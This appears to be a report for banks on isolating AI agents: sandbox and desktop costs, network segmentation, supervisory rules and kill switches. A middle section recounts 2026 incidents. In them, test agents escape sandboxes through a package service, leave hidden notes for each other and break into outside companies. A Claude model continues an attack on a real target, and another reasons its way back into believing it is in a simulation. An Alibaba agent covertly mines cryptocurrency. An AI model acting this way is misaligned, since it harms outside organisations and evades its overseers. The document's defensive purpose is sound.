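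Some newer systems share memory more efficiently. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that takes memory back from Firecracker microVMs while they wait for the model and gives it to agents that are running tools. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, raised the number of live containers on one machine from roughly 1,000 to over 2,500 before performance suffered, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Sharing weakens isolation slightly, because a hostile agent that uses as much memory as it can may slow down or crash other agents on the same machine. The bank still needs a hard memory limit for each agent, and should keep agents that handle payments off machines it has deliberately overfilled.

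Sandboxes are a small part of the cost of AI work. Yan and colleagues estimated that their sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the graphics processors used in the same training runs. A bank that rents its model by the call will have a different ratio, but it can leave sandboxes idle for a good deal of time before the cost becomes noticeable.

### Duplicated environments

Separate networks have a cost that doesn't depend on how much the agents do. Suppose each agent's VPC has five paid private endpoints: two for the image registry and one each for logs, the model and the tool gateway. AWS recommends subnets in at least two zones, so the bank pays for each endpoint twice. At an assumed price of one cent an hour per endpoint in each zone, they cost $73 a month for each agent.

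Endpoints for one payments agent's VPC cost $73 a month, which is trivial. If the bank gave each of its 200 agents a separate VPC, it would pay $14,600 a month, and a second set for testing would double that. Staff would also have to keep 400 sets of routes and rules correct, which would probably cost more than the endpoints and create more chances for error. The bank can instead put agents with similar jobs and the same permitted destinations in one VPC, and reserve separate accounts for agents that can affect money.

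### Desktops and screenshots

A virtual desktop uses far more resources than a container. *MacAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on macOS virtual machines, and a host with 64 GB of memory could run at most seven of them at once. Start-up took about five minutes when the full 52 GB disk was copied for each new machine. When the machines shared one original disk and stored only their own changes, start-up took under 30 seconds and each machine needed only about 1 GB of extra disk space.

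If a bank resets its desktops between payments, 1,600 resets a day take about 133 hours of machine time at five minutes each, or about 13 hours at 30 seconds each. Windows desktops from Microsoft or AWS will have different reset times, which the bank should measure before it decides how many machines to rent.

Suppose a desktop costs 50 cents an hour and each repair keeps it busy for 143 seconds. The 1,600 repairs then need about 64 hours a day, which costs $32. Two mistakes could raise this considerably:

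- **Leaving the pool on.** Twelve desktops that run around the clock cost $144 a day, although the agents use them for less than a quarter of that time.
- **Holding a desktop during approval.** If the agent kept its desktop for ten minutes while a clerk considered each of the 1,120 larger payments, the bank would pay for another 187 hours, or $93.

Reading the screen can cost more than the desktop itself. Companies that rent out models usually charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, and they convert images into tokens too. Suppose a screenshot counts as 1,200 tokens, a million input tokens cost $3, and the agent needs 20 screenshots to find a supplier in the old customer program. A direct tool call would return the same record as 300 tokens of text.

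| Method | Input tokens per lookup | Cost of 1,600 lookups a day | Time per lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, all earlier screenshots resent at each step | 252,000 | $1,210 | 71 seconds |
| Screen, only the latest screenshot sent | 24,000 | $115 | 71 seconds |
| Direct tool call | 300 | $1.44 | 3.5 seconds |

The first row is so large because the model has no memory between calls, so the agent's program sends the whole history again at every step. The first call includes one screenshot and the twentieth includes 20, for a total of 210 across all the calls. If each screenshot takes *k* tokens, a lookup with *n* screenshots uses *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens for them, so twice as many screens use nearly four times as many tokens. Many model companies charge less for text and pictures they have already processed, which reduces the gap but doesn't close it.

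Dropping old screenshots saves about 90% here, but the agent may forget what an earlier screen showed. It can keep short text notes instead. A scripted tool that performs the lookup inside the desktop avoids most of the screenshots.

### Where stronger isolation is cheap

By Moore and Zenla's figures, moving the repair agent from an ordinary container to Kata would add about 1.3 seconds to each start. That is 36 minutes a day across all 1,600 repairs, but the delay to each one would be too short for anyone to notice. An attacker would then have to break out of a virtual machine. Clerks spend about 37 hours a day reviewing the 1,120 larger payments, which costs $1,480 at an assumed $40 an hour. A bank that wants to save money on this agent should look first at the approvals and the screenshots.

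MicroVMs can cost more than these times suggest because of the hardware they need. Firecracker and Kata require either a whole physical server or a cloud machine that can run virtual machines inside it. Moore and Zenla put the price of a physical server on AWS at over $4 an hour, or about $35,000 a year, so renting one makes sense only for a bank with many agents to run on it. AWS now lets some of its ordinary virtual machines run others inside them. Yan and colleagues tested this arrangement with a system called CubeSandbox. It restored a small microVM in 0.08 seconds, but when 10,000 requests arrived together, it delivered only 7,740 usable sandboxes. The researchers note that they may not have set it up well.

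Start-up time also matters for very short scripts. *Sandlock* (2026) points out that a container or microVM is out of proportion to a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. A new Firecracker machine would take about 20 times as long to start as the script takes to run. The repair agent's parsing scripts are similarly short. The bank could restore a machine from a snapshot for each script, or keep one script sandbox for the whole payment and delete it at the end. The second option takes less time and weakens isolation only a little, because every script in that sandbox works on the same payment.

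## Isolation failures in 2026 and what banks changed

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached systems outside the environments meant to contain them. The agents were in testing or training, and none of them worked for a bank. The disclosures are still some of the best public evidence of how isolation fails, because the companies described what went wrong and how long they took to notice.

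### A permitted service with a route to the internet

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems to decide which safeguards they need before release. In July, agents in one of these tests escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model running with fewer safeguards than the company's public products.

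The sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software from an internal package service. That service could reach the internet to download packages, and the agents exploited flaws in it to send out their own requests. Although the agents were supposed to work separately, they also used the service to leave notes for each other, so one could continue where another had stopped.

| Date | Event |
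|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note in the package service |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service fail, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents regain internet access the same day |
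| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI took 55 days after the first unintended internet access to understand what its agents were doing. The managers who handled the July failure did not know about the notes or grasp their significance. Their repairs closed one route out and happened to erase the notes, but the agents soon found another route and started new notes.

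OpenAI has software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts. The intruders had obtained some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had altered its public models.

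The investigators first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It recommends that other companies choose and check such a model before they need it. A bank has a further reason to do this, because the log of an attack on its systems could contain working passwords and customers' details.

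### Test environments left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a search through 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest case was in April.

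An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environments. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access and had asked them to find a piece of hidden information by breaking into another machine. They mostly assumed that the real systems were part of the exercise. When the evidence suggested otherwise, the three models responded in different ways. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still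 in a simulation. An unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from these differences because the models were in different situations.

The false statement about internet access seems to have made matters worse. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A bank could easily make the same mistake by telling its repair agent that it is working on test data after someone has connected the agent to the live queue.

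Nobody noticed these intrusions as they happened. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected them. Anthropic found all three intrusions within a day of starting its review, so the evidence was already in its records, in one case since April.

A month later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants testers to verify that configuration before every test. Trying to fetch a public web page from inside the original environments would probably have revealed the mistake in seconds. Anthropic has also added a monitor to its own tests that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

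### Unexpected traffic from training servers

An agent called ROME caused a similar problem during training. A research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME and described it in *Let It Flow* (2025). In March 2026, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Its instructions mentioned neither. Axios gives no figure for the computing power or money involved.

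The agent opened the connection from the inside, so firewall rules against incoming traffic didn't prevent it. A bank therefore also needs rules for outgoing traffic. Alibaba Cloud's firewall did flag a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*.

The violations recurred over several training runs with no obvious pattern. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that the team compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently appeared while the agent was using tools and running code. The researchers then tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training.

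A bank that wants to do the same needs accurate clocks and a way to tell which agent sent which traffic. If several agents share a network interface, the firewall's log may show that one of them did something wrong but not which one.

### How far these cases apply to banks

After Anthropic's first disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that two announcements in nine days showed the risk was no longer hypothetical, though they did not establish an industry pattern. Czech public television's ČT24 reported in *Banky se obávají AI agentů. I svých vlastních* that by November Anthropic had disclosed four cases, and Google had confirmed that a Gemini model reached the systems of three companies during a security test in May.

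A bank's agents will probably behave better than these did, because OpenAI and Anthropic had reduced the safeguards on their models to measure what the models could do. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

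The work was also unusual, and it gave the agents much more reason to look for a way out than a task like correcting a country code would. In a security test, a model has to break into something, and Anthropic notes that such tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Some of OpenAI's tasks may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the incident.

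However, a hundredfold improvement may not be enough for a bank that runs agents all day. Suppose an agent without safeguards tried to break out in one session in 1,000, and safeguards cut that rate to one in 100,000. With 1,600 sessions a day, the invented bank would still see an attempt about every two months. The real rate for payment repairs is unknown and could be far lower. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines also has to supply safeguards that a commercial AI company might otherwise provide.

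Some tasks at banks are also impossible to complete honestly, such as repairing a payment that names a supplier who appears nowhere in the customer's record. The bank should give the repair agent a tool for passing such payments to a clerk, and should not count these handoffs as failures when measuring the agent's performance. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken, which should make them more likely to use such a tool.

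The biggest difference between banks and these AI companies is that a bank's agent may start with permission to read customers' records or propose changes to payments, so it can do serious harm without escaping from anything. OpenAI's agents had to find and combine several unknown flaws before they reached anything valuable, and Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no access to its own sensitive systems.

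For this reason, banks can learn from the cases how an agent's isolation might fail, but can't reliably estimate how often their own agents will misbehave. Banks also have package services with internet access, outside suppliers who misunderstand a setting, and logs that nobody reads. A fraudster who took over the repair agent with a forged payment note could use any open route that a misbehaving model could find by itself.

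The cases also suggest that banks shouldn't plan on quick detection. If the repair agent stayed within its normal limits but had no total cap, a 55-day fault could cost the invented bank €132 million.

### What US banks changed

On 23 November 2026, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own agents in response to the incidents at technology companies. It cited unnamed people in banking and the wider industry. The table shows how many of them supported each point, based on the full version of the report in the Hindustan Times.

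| What banks are doing | Sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems, and getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity | Four |
| Studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials | Four |
| Reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent and identify the processes it created | Four |
| Testing, reinforcing or extending access controls that already existed | Three |
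| Separating agents more firmly from other technology, and managing their access through existing identity programmes | Two |
| Giving agents fewer credentials, and limiting the activities and systems they are authorised for | Two |
| Keeping test environments apart from the systems used in daily operations | Two |
| Limiting how long agents can keep working | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do, to reduce both its cost and the possible damage | One |
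| Keeping passwords and records out of agents' reach | One |
| Recording which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved | One |
| Testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One |

Several banks also set up internal teams to study how the models had got around their restrictions and whether the banks had similar weaknesses. One source said the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models.

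These numbers are counts of people rather than banks, so four sources might describe four banks or one, and a point with a single source could be true of only one institution. Reuters doesn't report how long banks let an agent run or how much work they allow it to do. According to the sources, banks are already limiting access, but they are still "studying" how to catch an agent that has an employee's password and "reviewing" kill switches, so these controls may not be ready.

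The sources knew of no bank affected by such an incident. A German version of the report, cash.ch's *Insider*, says only that no large financial institution had been a target. Either version is only limited reassurance, because the organisations that Claude broke into noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

Most of the changes address weaknesses that the incidents exposed. Separating test environments from live systems would limit the damage from a mistake like the one at Irregular, and better monitoring could help firms understand an incident sooner than the weeks or months it took in these cases. But Reuters does not mention package services or other shared systems, which OpenAI's agents used to escape.

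Time limits on sessions are also less useful if agents share storage. OpenAI's agents used their notes to pass discoveries from one test run to another. A bank that shortens its agents' sessions therefore also has to remove any storage the sessions share.

### How prepared bankers thought they were

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) gives some idea of how ready banks were to stop an AI system. It reports an April survey, taken before the July incidents, of 230 US banking professionals at institutions ranging from community banks to those with over $50 billion in assets under management. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance services to banks, so it benefits when they feel unprepared.

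When asked in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared, about 38% of respondents chose regulatory reporting for AI failures and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. The remaining 28% chose either compensating customers and putting things right for them, or preparing for adversarial attacks.

The figure in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* is the sum of the survey's two largest groups. Each respondent named the weakest of four areas, so the survey does not show how many banks lack a kill switch or failure reporting. Someone whose bank had excellent reporting and a slightly less polished kill switch would have chosen the kill switch. A bank with no kill switch would not appear in the 34% who chose that area if its respondent thought its reporting was even worse. The survey also counted individuals, some of whom may work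 for the same bank.

Wolters Kluwer made a similar mistake in its press release, which describes the 34% as respondents who said that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place" (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). The survey question was not about whether the protocols were in place. The survey does suggest that, in April, many bankers saw stopping or reporting a faulty AI system as a relative weak spot. Supervisors were asking banks about kill switches by June, according to The Daily Record (2026).

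A kill switch is also only part of being prepared. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker that a bank needs a rehearsed plan that settles who has the authority to stop the system, what triggers the decision, what replaces the system, and who informs the regulator and customers. OpenAI's experience supports him, because its tests continued after some of its staff saw forbidden internet access in late May. The company has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

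Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, argued in the same article that most institutions have not defined what abnormal behaviour looks like, so they would not know when to use the switch. He recommended slowing or restricting a system before stopping it completely, because a sudden shutdown can itself disrupt payments.

The invented bank could apply this to its repair agent in stages. After a few unusual refusals at the tool gateway, it would cut automatic corrections from 20 an hour to five. If the refusals continued, every correction would go to a clerk. A clear sign of attack, such as an attempt to reach the ledger, would trigger the full kill switch immediately.

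The bank also needs a rule for alerts that nobody can explain. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the invented bank cut the repair agent to five automatic corrections an hour as soon as the alert arrived, false corrections during that half hour would cost at most €12,500.

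## What supervisors and industry rules require

Most of the rules that apply to a bank's AI agents cover computer systems in general and don't mention agents. How binding a rule is depends on its type. A regulation binds the bank by law, while supervisory guidance describes what examiners look for and usually leaves the bank some choice. An industry standard binds the bank by contract, because the bank must accept it to send Swift messages or handle card payments.

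*Super Intelligence* (2026), the main US document on agents, is guidance that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued to its own examiners in November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI.

| Rule | Force in late 2026 | How it reaches agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding since January 2025 | General duties for computer systems |
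| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 | General duties for AI in listed uses, such as credit scoring |
| SEC market access rule | Binding | General duties for trading systems |
| OCC framework | Guidance for examiners | Names agents |
| US model-risk guidance | Guidance | Names agents in order to exclude them |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Guidance | Names agents |
| Swift's customer security framework | Contract | General duties for Swift systems |
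| PCI DSS, the card industry's standard | Contract | General duties for systems near card data |

### The EU's resilience act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, investment firms and most other financial companies in the EU. Article 9 requires them to design their networks so that they can instantly cut or segment connections to stop a problem from spreading. Legislators wrote the rule with cyberattacks in mind, but a bank needs the same ability to cut off a misbehaving AI agent.

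Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, a technical standard under the act, requires a bank to segment its networks according to the importance of the functions they support, document its connections and data flows, and keep test environments apart from live ones. The bank must also review the firewall rules around critical or important functions at least every six months. At the invented bank, that review would cover the repair agent's VPC, the tool gateway and the commit service. The standard doesn't prescribe an architecture, so a bank could put the agents in a subnet next to the ledger and still comply if it could justify the firewall rules between them.

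DORA also requires yearly tests of the systems behind critical or important functions. Supervisors select some firms, mostly large ones, which must also hire testers to imitate real attackers against live systems at least every three years. A bank could ask those testers to start from a hijacked agent.

According to *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking* (Graham, 2026), a firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Graham works for a company that sells software for running agents. Four hours is too short to reconstruct events from raw logs, so the bank needs records that quickly show which payments an agent touched. Neither deadline starts until someone notices the problem, so a bank with a 55-day blind spot like OpenAI's could still report on time. However, it would probably have breached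 DORA's separate duty to detect unusual activity promptly.

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop control that halts them "in a safe state". Graham takes this to mean that killing a process mid-transaction won't comply. The repair agent probably isn't high-risk, since the act's list for finance covers uses such as scoring people's creditworthiness, but its kill switch freezes the payment queue before it stops the machines.

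### Swift's secure zone and the card standard

Swift runs the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. In 2016, thieves used Bangladesh Bank's Swift connection to steal $81 million, and Swift responded with security controls for its customers. Banks that run Swift software themselves must keep it in a secure zone, separated from their general office network and from the internet. Swift revises the controls every year, and customers must attest that they comply and support the claim with an independent assessment.

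The repair agent should stay outside this zone. The commit service can pass a corrected payment to the payments system, which sends it on to the Swift software, so the agent never connects to the Swift software itself. If the bank gave the agent a virtual desktop with Swift's operator screen, the agent would be working inside the zone. Every screenshot would then leave the zone for the model's operator, which is hard to reconcile with the zone's purpose.

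PCI DSS covers systems that store, process or transmit card data, systems connected to them, and anything else that could affect their security. The standard doesn't require segmentation, but without segmentation the bank's whole network falls under the assessment. A bank that segments its network to narrow the assessment must have penetration testers check at least once a year that the separation works. Companies that handle card data for others need this check every six months.

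Suppose the invented bank runs a second agent for disputed card payments. If the agent can query the card database, the agent, its sandbox and its segment are all in scope. If the gateway returns only the last four digits of a card number, and the agent has no other path to the database and no way to change its settings, an assessor might accept that the agent's segment is out of scope, though the gateway would remain in scope. Excluding the segment would save the bank a lot of assessment work, but the assessor would have considered only card data. The agent could still leak customers' addresses or approve refunds to a fraudster.

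### What US examiners ask

By June 2026, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. Three unnamed sources described the questions to Reuters, whose report appeared as The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*:

- **Data access.** Can a tool reach data beyond its authorised limits, or infer it by combining what it finds in several systems?
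- **Vendors.** Do suppliers and their subcontractors meet the bank's own security standards, and can the bank leave a supplier that suffers a breach?
- **Human oversight.** Who has the authority to intervene?
- **Kill switches.** Can the bank shut the system down?

The examiners were gathering information and did not prescribe answers. By October, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) were asking specifically about agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). They wanted to know what stops an agent from exceeding its authority and whether the bank can trace the agent's decisions.

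Since 2011, US supervisors had published detailed expectations for how banks test and document their models. On 17 April 2026 they replaced these with shorter guidance, known as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC, which excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The new guidance also states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to manage the risks. This is surely right, since an agent that sends money to the wrong account causes an operational loss whether or not it is classed as a model.

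The November framework partly fills the gap. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to give more weight to the consequences of a failure than to the sophistication of the technology. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the highest of the framework's four illustrative risk tiers is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money. The repair agent would probably be in or near that tier because its smaller corrections take effect without review. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also expects examiners to look harder at payment agents (*OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems*, 2026).

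The OCC suggests that a bank may describe an agent's limits in testable terms and treat activity outside them as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable", according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). A bank that does this would record a failure if the repair agent found a database password and used it, even to fix a payment correctly. The OCC also recognises that an agent can do harm while running normally in a technical sense, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. A monitor that checks only whether the agent is running would miss such harm.

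The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners can still use it when they apply existing duties, so a national bank would be unwise to ignore it.

Other US guidance was still changing in late 2026. Supervisors had proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on suppliers, with comments due by 16 November, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC was asking how its technology examinations could distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experiments.

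Brokers have firmer record-keeping duties. Under SEC Rule 17a-4, they must keep communications for three years and certain other records for six, either in a form that nobody can alter or with a complete trail of changes. Graham argues that an agent's prompts and tool requests count as records when they amount to a communication sent or received.

### Britain, Singapore, Hong Kong and mainland China

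Mainland China has taken the strictest position on agents in finance, although its warnings concerned one product, OpenClaw. In March 2026 the national internet emergency centre warned of prompt injection and malicious add-ons, and the industry ministry warned of mistaken trades and account takeovers. The China Internet Finance Association then told firms not to use uncertified autonomous agents in core processes that involve money or customer information, according to GMT Eight's *“Lobster” Contained* (2026). The association's notice is not law, but several banks also received notices from supervisors, and some banned the software internally.

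Britain has published no comparable restriction, and its 2023 principles on model risk still cover generative AI. A US bank's London subsidiary may therefore have to meet expectations that no longer apply to its parent. Graham reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

Singapore's central bank has consulted on guidelines that would require firms to list all their uses of AI and assess how much each one matters. Firms would have 12 months to comply once the guidelines are final. A Singapore industry group published a handbook in January 2026 that explicitly covers agents. Hong Kong's supervisors opened a joint regulatory sandbox for generative AI in March, but it includes no rule for isolating agents.

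The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted on good practice in June. It doubts that people can monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. In its reply, JPMorgan Chase said it is adopting practices for agents including minimal access, traceable actions, circuit breakers and a way for people to override the agents. The OCC suggests similar practices, so an international bank could probably use much of the same evidence everywhere it operates.

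### Evidence a bank can show

If an examiner asks whether the repair agent can reach the ledger, the firm could provide a network diagram, a written policy or a test result. The test result is the most useful, especially if someone who didn't build the network ran the test.

| Evidence | What the invented bank could produce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network path tests | A search for routes from the agent's VPC to the ledger, repeated after every rule change | Links the tool can't trace, such as shared storage |
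| Attempts to cross the boundary | Connections tried from inside the sandbox, with the network's record of each refusal | Routes that nobody tried |
| Access records | Core systems' own logs of each request from the gateway | Misuse that looks like normal work |
| Approval records | What the clerk saw, the decision and the time it took | Whether the clerk understood it |
| Shutdown drills | The time from the alarm to the agent's last action | How long a real attack would go unnoticed |
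| Exit plans | Results from a day of repairs without the provider | A sudden failure on a busier day |

The bank should also check that its tests work, because a broken test might pass even when a forbidden route is open. It can open such a route in a copy of the network and confirm that the path search and the connection attempts both detect it.

The receiving system's log is better evidence of what an agent accessed than anything the agent reports about itself, as a security company's co-founder argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The bank also has to keep these logs long enough to trace a breach that is confirmed months later. Google took roughly four months to confirm its model's May breach, so a firm that deleted logs after 90 days would have lost the record of how such an intrusion began.

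Approval records should include how many of the bank's false test proposals the clerks caught, and how many they were shown. Even if clerks caught all of 60 false proposals, the bank could be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about one in 20, because clerks who miss one in 20 would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 60 (0.95⁶⁰). Applying this result to real fraud assumes that the false proposals are as hard to spot.

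A shutdown drill should check that stopped agents can no longer use any system, and should include agents that work together, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. The drill also tests the invented bank's assumption, used in its loss calculation, that a shutdown takes half an hour. If an unannounced drill took 50 minutes, the maximum loss before any total cap would rise from €50,000 to about €83,000. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an incident. These exercises can reveal that nobody knows who is in charge, but they can't test whether an old password still works.

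### What a cloud certificate leaves out

Cloud providers show customers certificates and audit reports, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. The auditors examine how the provider protects its buildings, controls its staff's access and runs its services, but not the routes, firewall rules or endpoint policies that each customer chooses. A bank could run the repair agent on AgentCore with the default public endpoint or in an isolated VPC, and AWS's certificates would be valid either way.

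The certificates are still useful for things the bank can't test, such as whether AWS controls its engineers' access to the machines that host the microVMs. The bank needs to check its own segment with path tests and connection attempts. Certification to ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, doesn't replace those tests either, because a company can have a certified management process and still misconfigure a firewall.

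Good segmentation also doesn't reduce dependence on one provider. Suppose the invented bank runs the agent, the tool gateway, the logs and the model on AWS, each in a separate account. An attacker in one account would struggle to reach the others, but a failure in a shared service could stop everything, including the controls for shutting down the agent. The bank can reduce this risk by running the commit service in its own data centre and letting it release payments only while it receives a fresh signal every minute from the monitoring system. If AWS fails, the signal stops and the commit service holds the payments.

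DORA requires banks to assess their dependence on a provider before they sign a contract for a critical or important function. The contract must give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit the provider, and the bank needs an exit plan that names alternatives. In November 2025, EU authorities placed AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and other large suppliers under direct oversight as critical providers. Graham notes that the list included no company that only makes AI models, and that model companies' standard terms mostly lack these audit rights. A bank that buys a model through its cloud provider may therefore record the provider but overlook the model.

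An exit plan for the repair agent has to cover both the cloud platform and the model. Containers built for Kubernetes are easier to move to another cloud than an agent that relies on AgentCore's sessions and policies, but the bank would have to rebuild and retest the network rules in either case. A replacement model may make different mistakes, so it needs its own tests on old payments. Until the new platform and model are both ready, clerks have to do the repairs.
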